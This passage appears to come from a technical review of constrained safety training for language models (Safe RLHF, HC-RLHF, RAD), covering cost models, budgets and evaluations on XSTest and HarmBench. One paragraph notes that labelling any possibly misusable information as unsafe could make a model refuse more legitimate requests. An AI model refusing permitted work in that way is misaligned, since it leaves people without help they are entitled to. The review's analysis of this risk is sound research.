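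Pandit and colleagues also argue that comparisons between answers can push a safe answer's cost above 0, because five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. This does not fit the formula that Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison also includes the safety labels of both answers. When a safe answer's cost is 0, its label pushes the cost down harder than a comparison with an even safer answer pushes it up. A real network can still give a safe answer a cost above 0, but the number of comparisons does not explain this.

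To fix this, they train a cost model only on safety labels, and it scores answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Because no score is negative, safe answers can no longer cancel out harmful ones in the average. If the average score is 0.05, at most 10% of answers can score 0.5 or more. They also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess over the budget. Human evaluators preferred the resulting language model to earlier ones in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new cost model scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on XSTest, which tests for excessive caution, but this does not measure how often the finished language model refuses.

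There is also evidence against the remedy. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier as the cost, it reduced harm much less than their combined cost model did. A classifier learns whether an answer is unsafe, but not which of two unsafe answers is worse, so it may give the language model less guidance on how to improve. Pandit and colleagues also label any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, which could cause more needless refusals.

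HC-RLHF has a different weakness. Its cost model learns only from comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary and a budget of 0 does not correspond to any particular level of harm. The final test can guarantee that the average score is within budget, but not that the answers are safe. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also assumes users' prompts stay like those in the test. RAD's constraint does not depend on the zero point because it compares two models' costs, but the shares of safe answers in the table above do.

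An independent judge can show whether an improvement is real. The cost model rated 96% of answers from RAD's Wang version as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini found the Wang version less harmful in 25% of comparisons and more harmful in 26%. The exponential version still had an advantage, 28% to 20%. The two evaluations used different prompts as well as different judges, so errors in the cost model may not be the only reason the Wang version lost its advantage.

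Human checks are the most direct remedy. The drop in harmful answers from 53.1% to 2.5% in Safe RLHF is convincing partly because people judged the answers. Collecting new judgements in every round also lets the cost model learn from the kinds of answers the language model currently gives. For tail risk, Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. HC-RLHF's final test could also use human labels. If people found no harmful answers among 300 chosen at random, the true rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence, provided their judgements were right and the prompts were typical.
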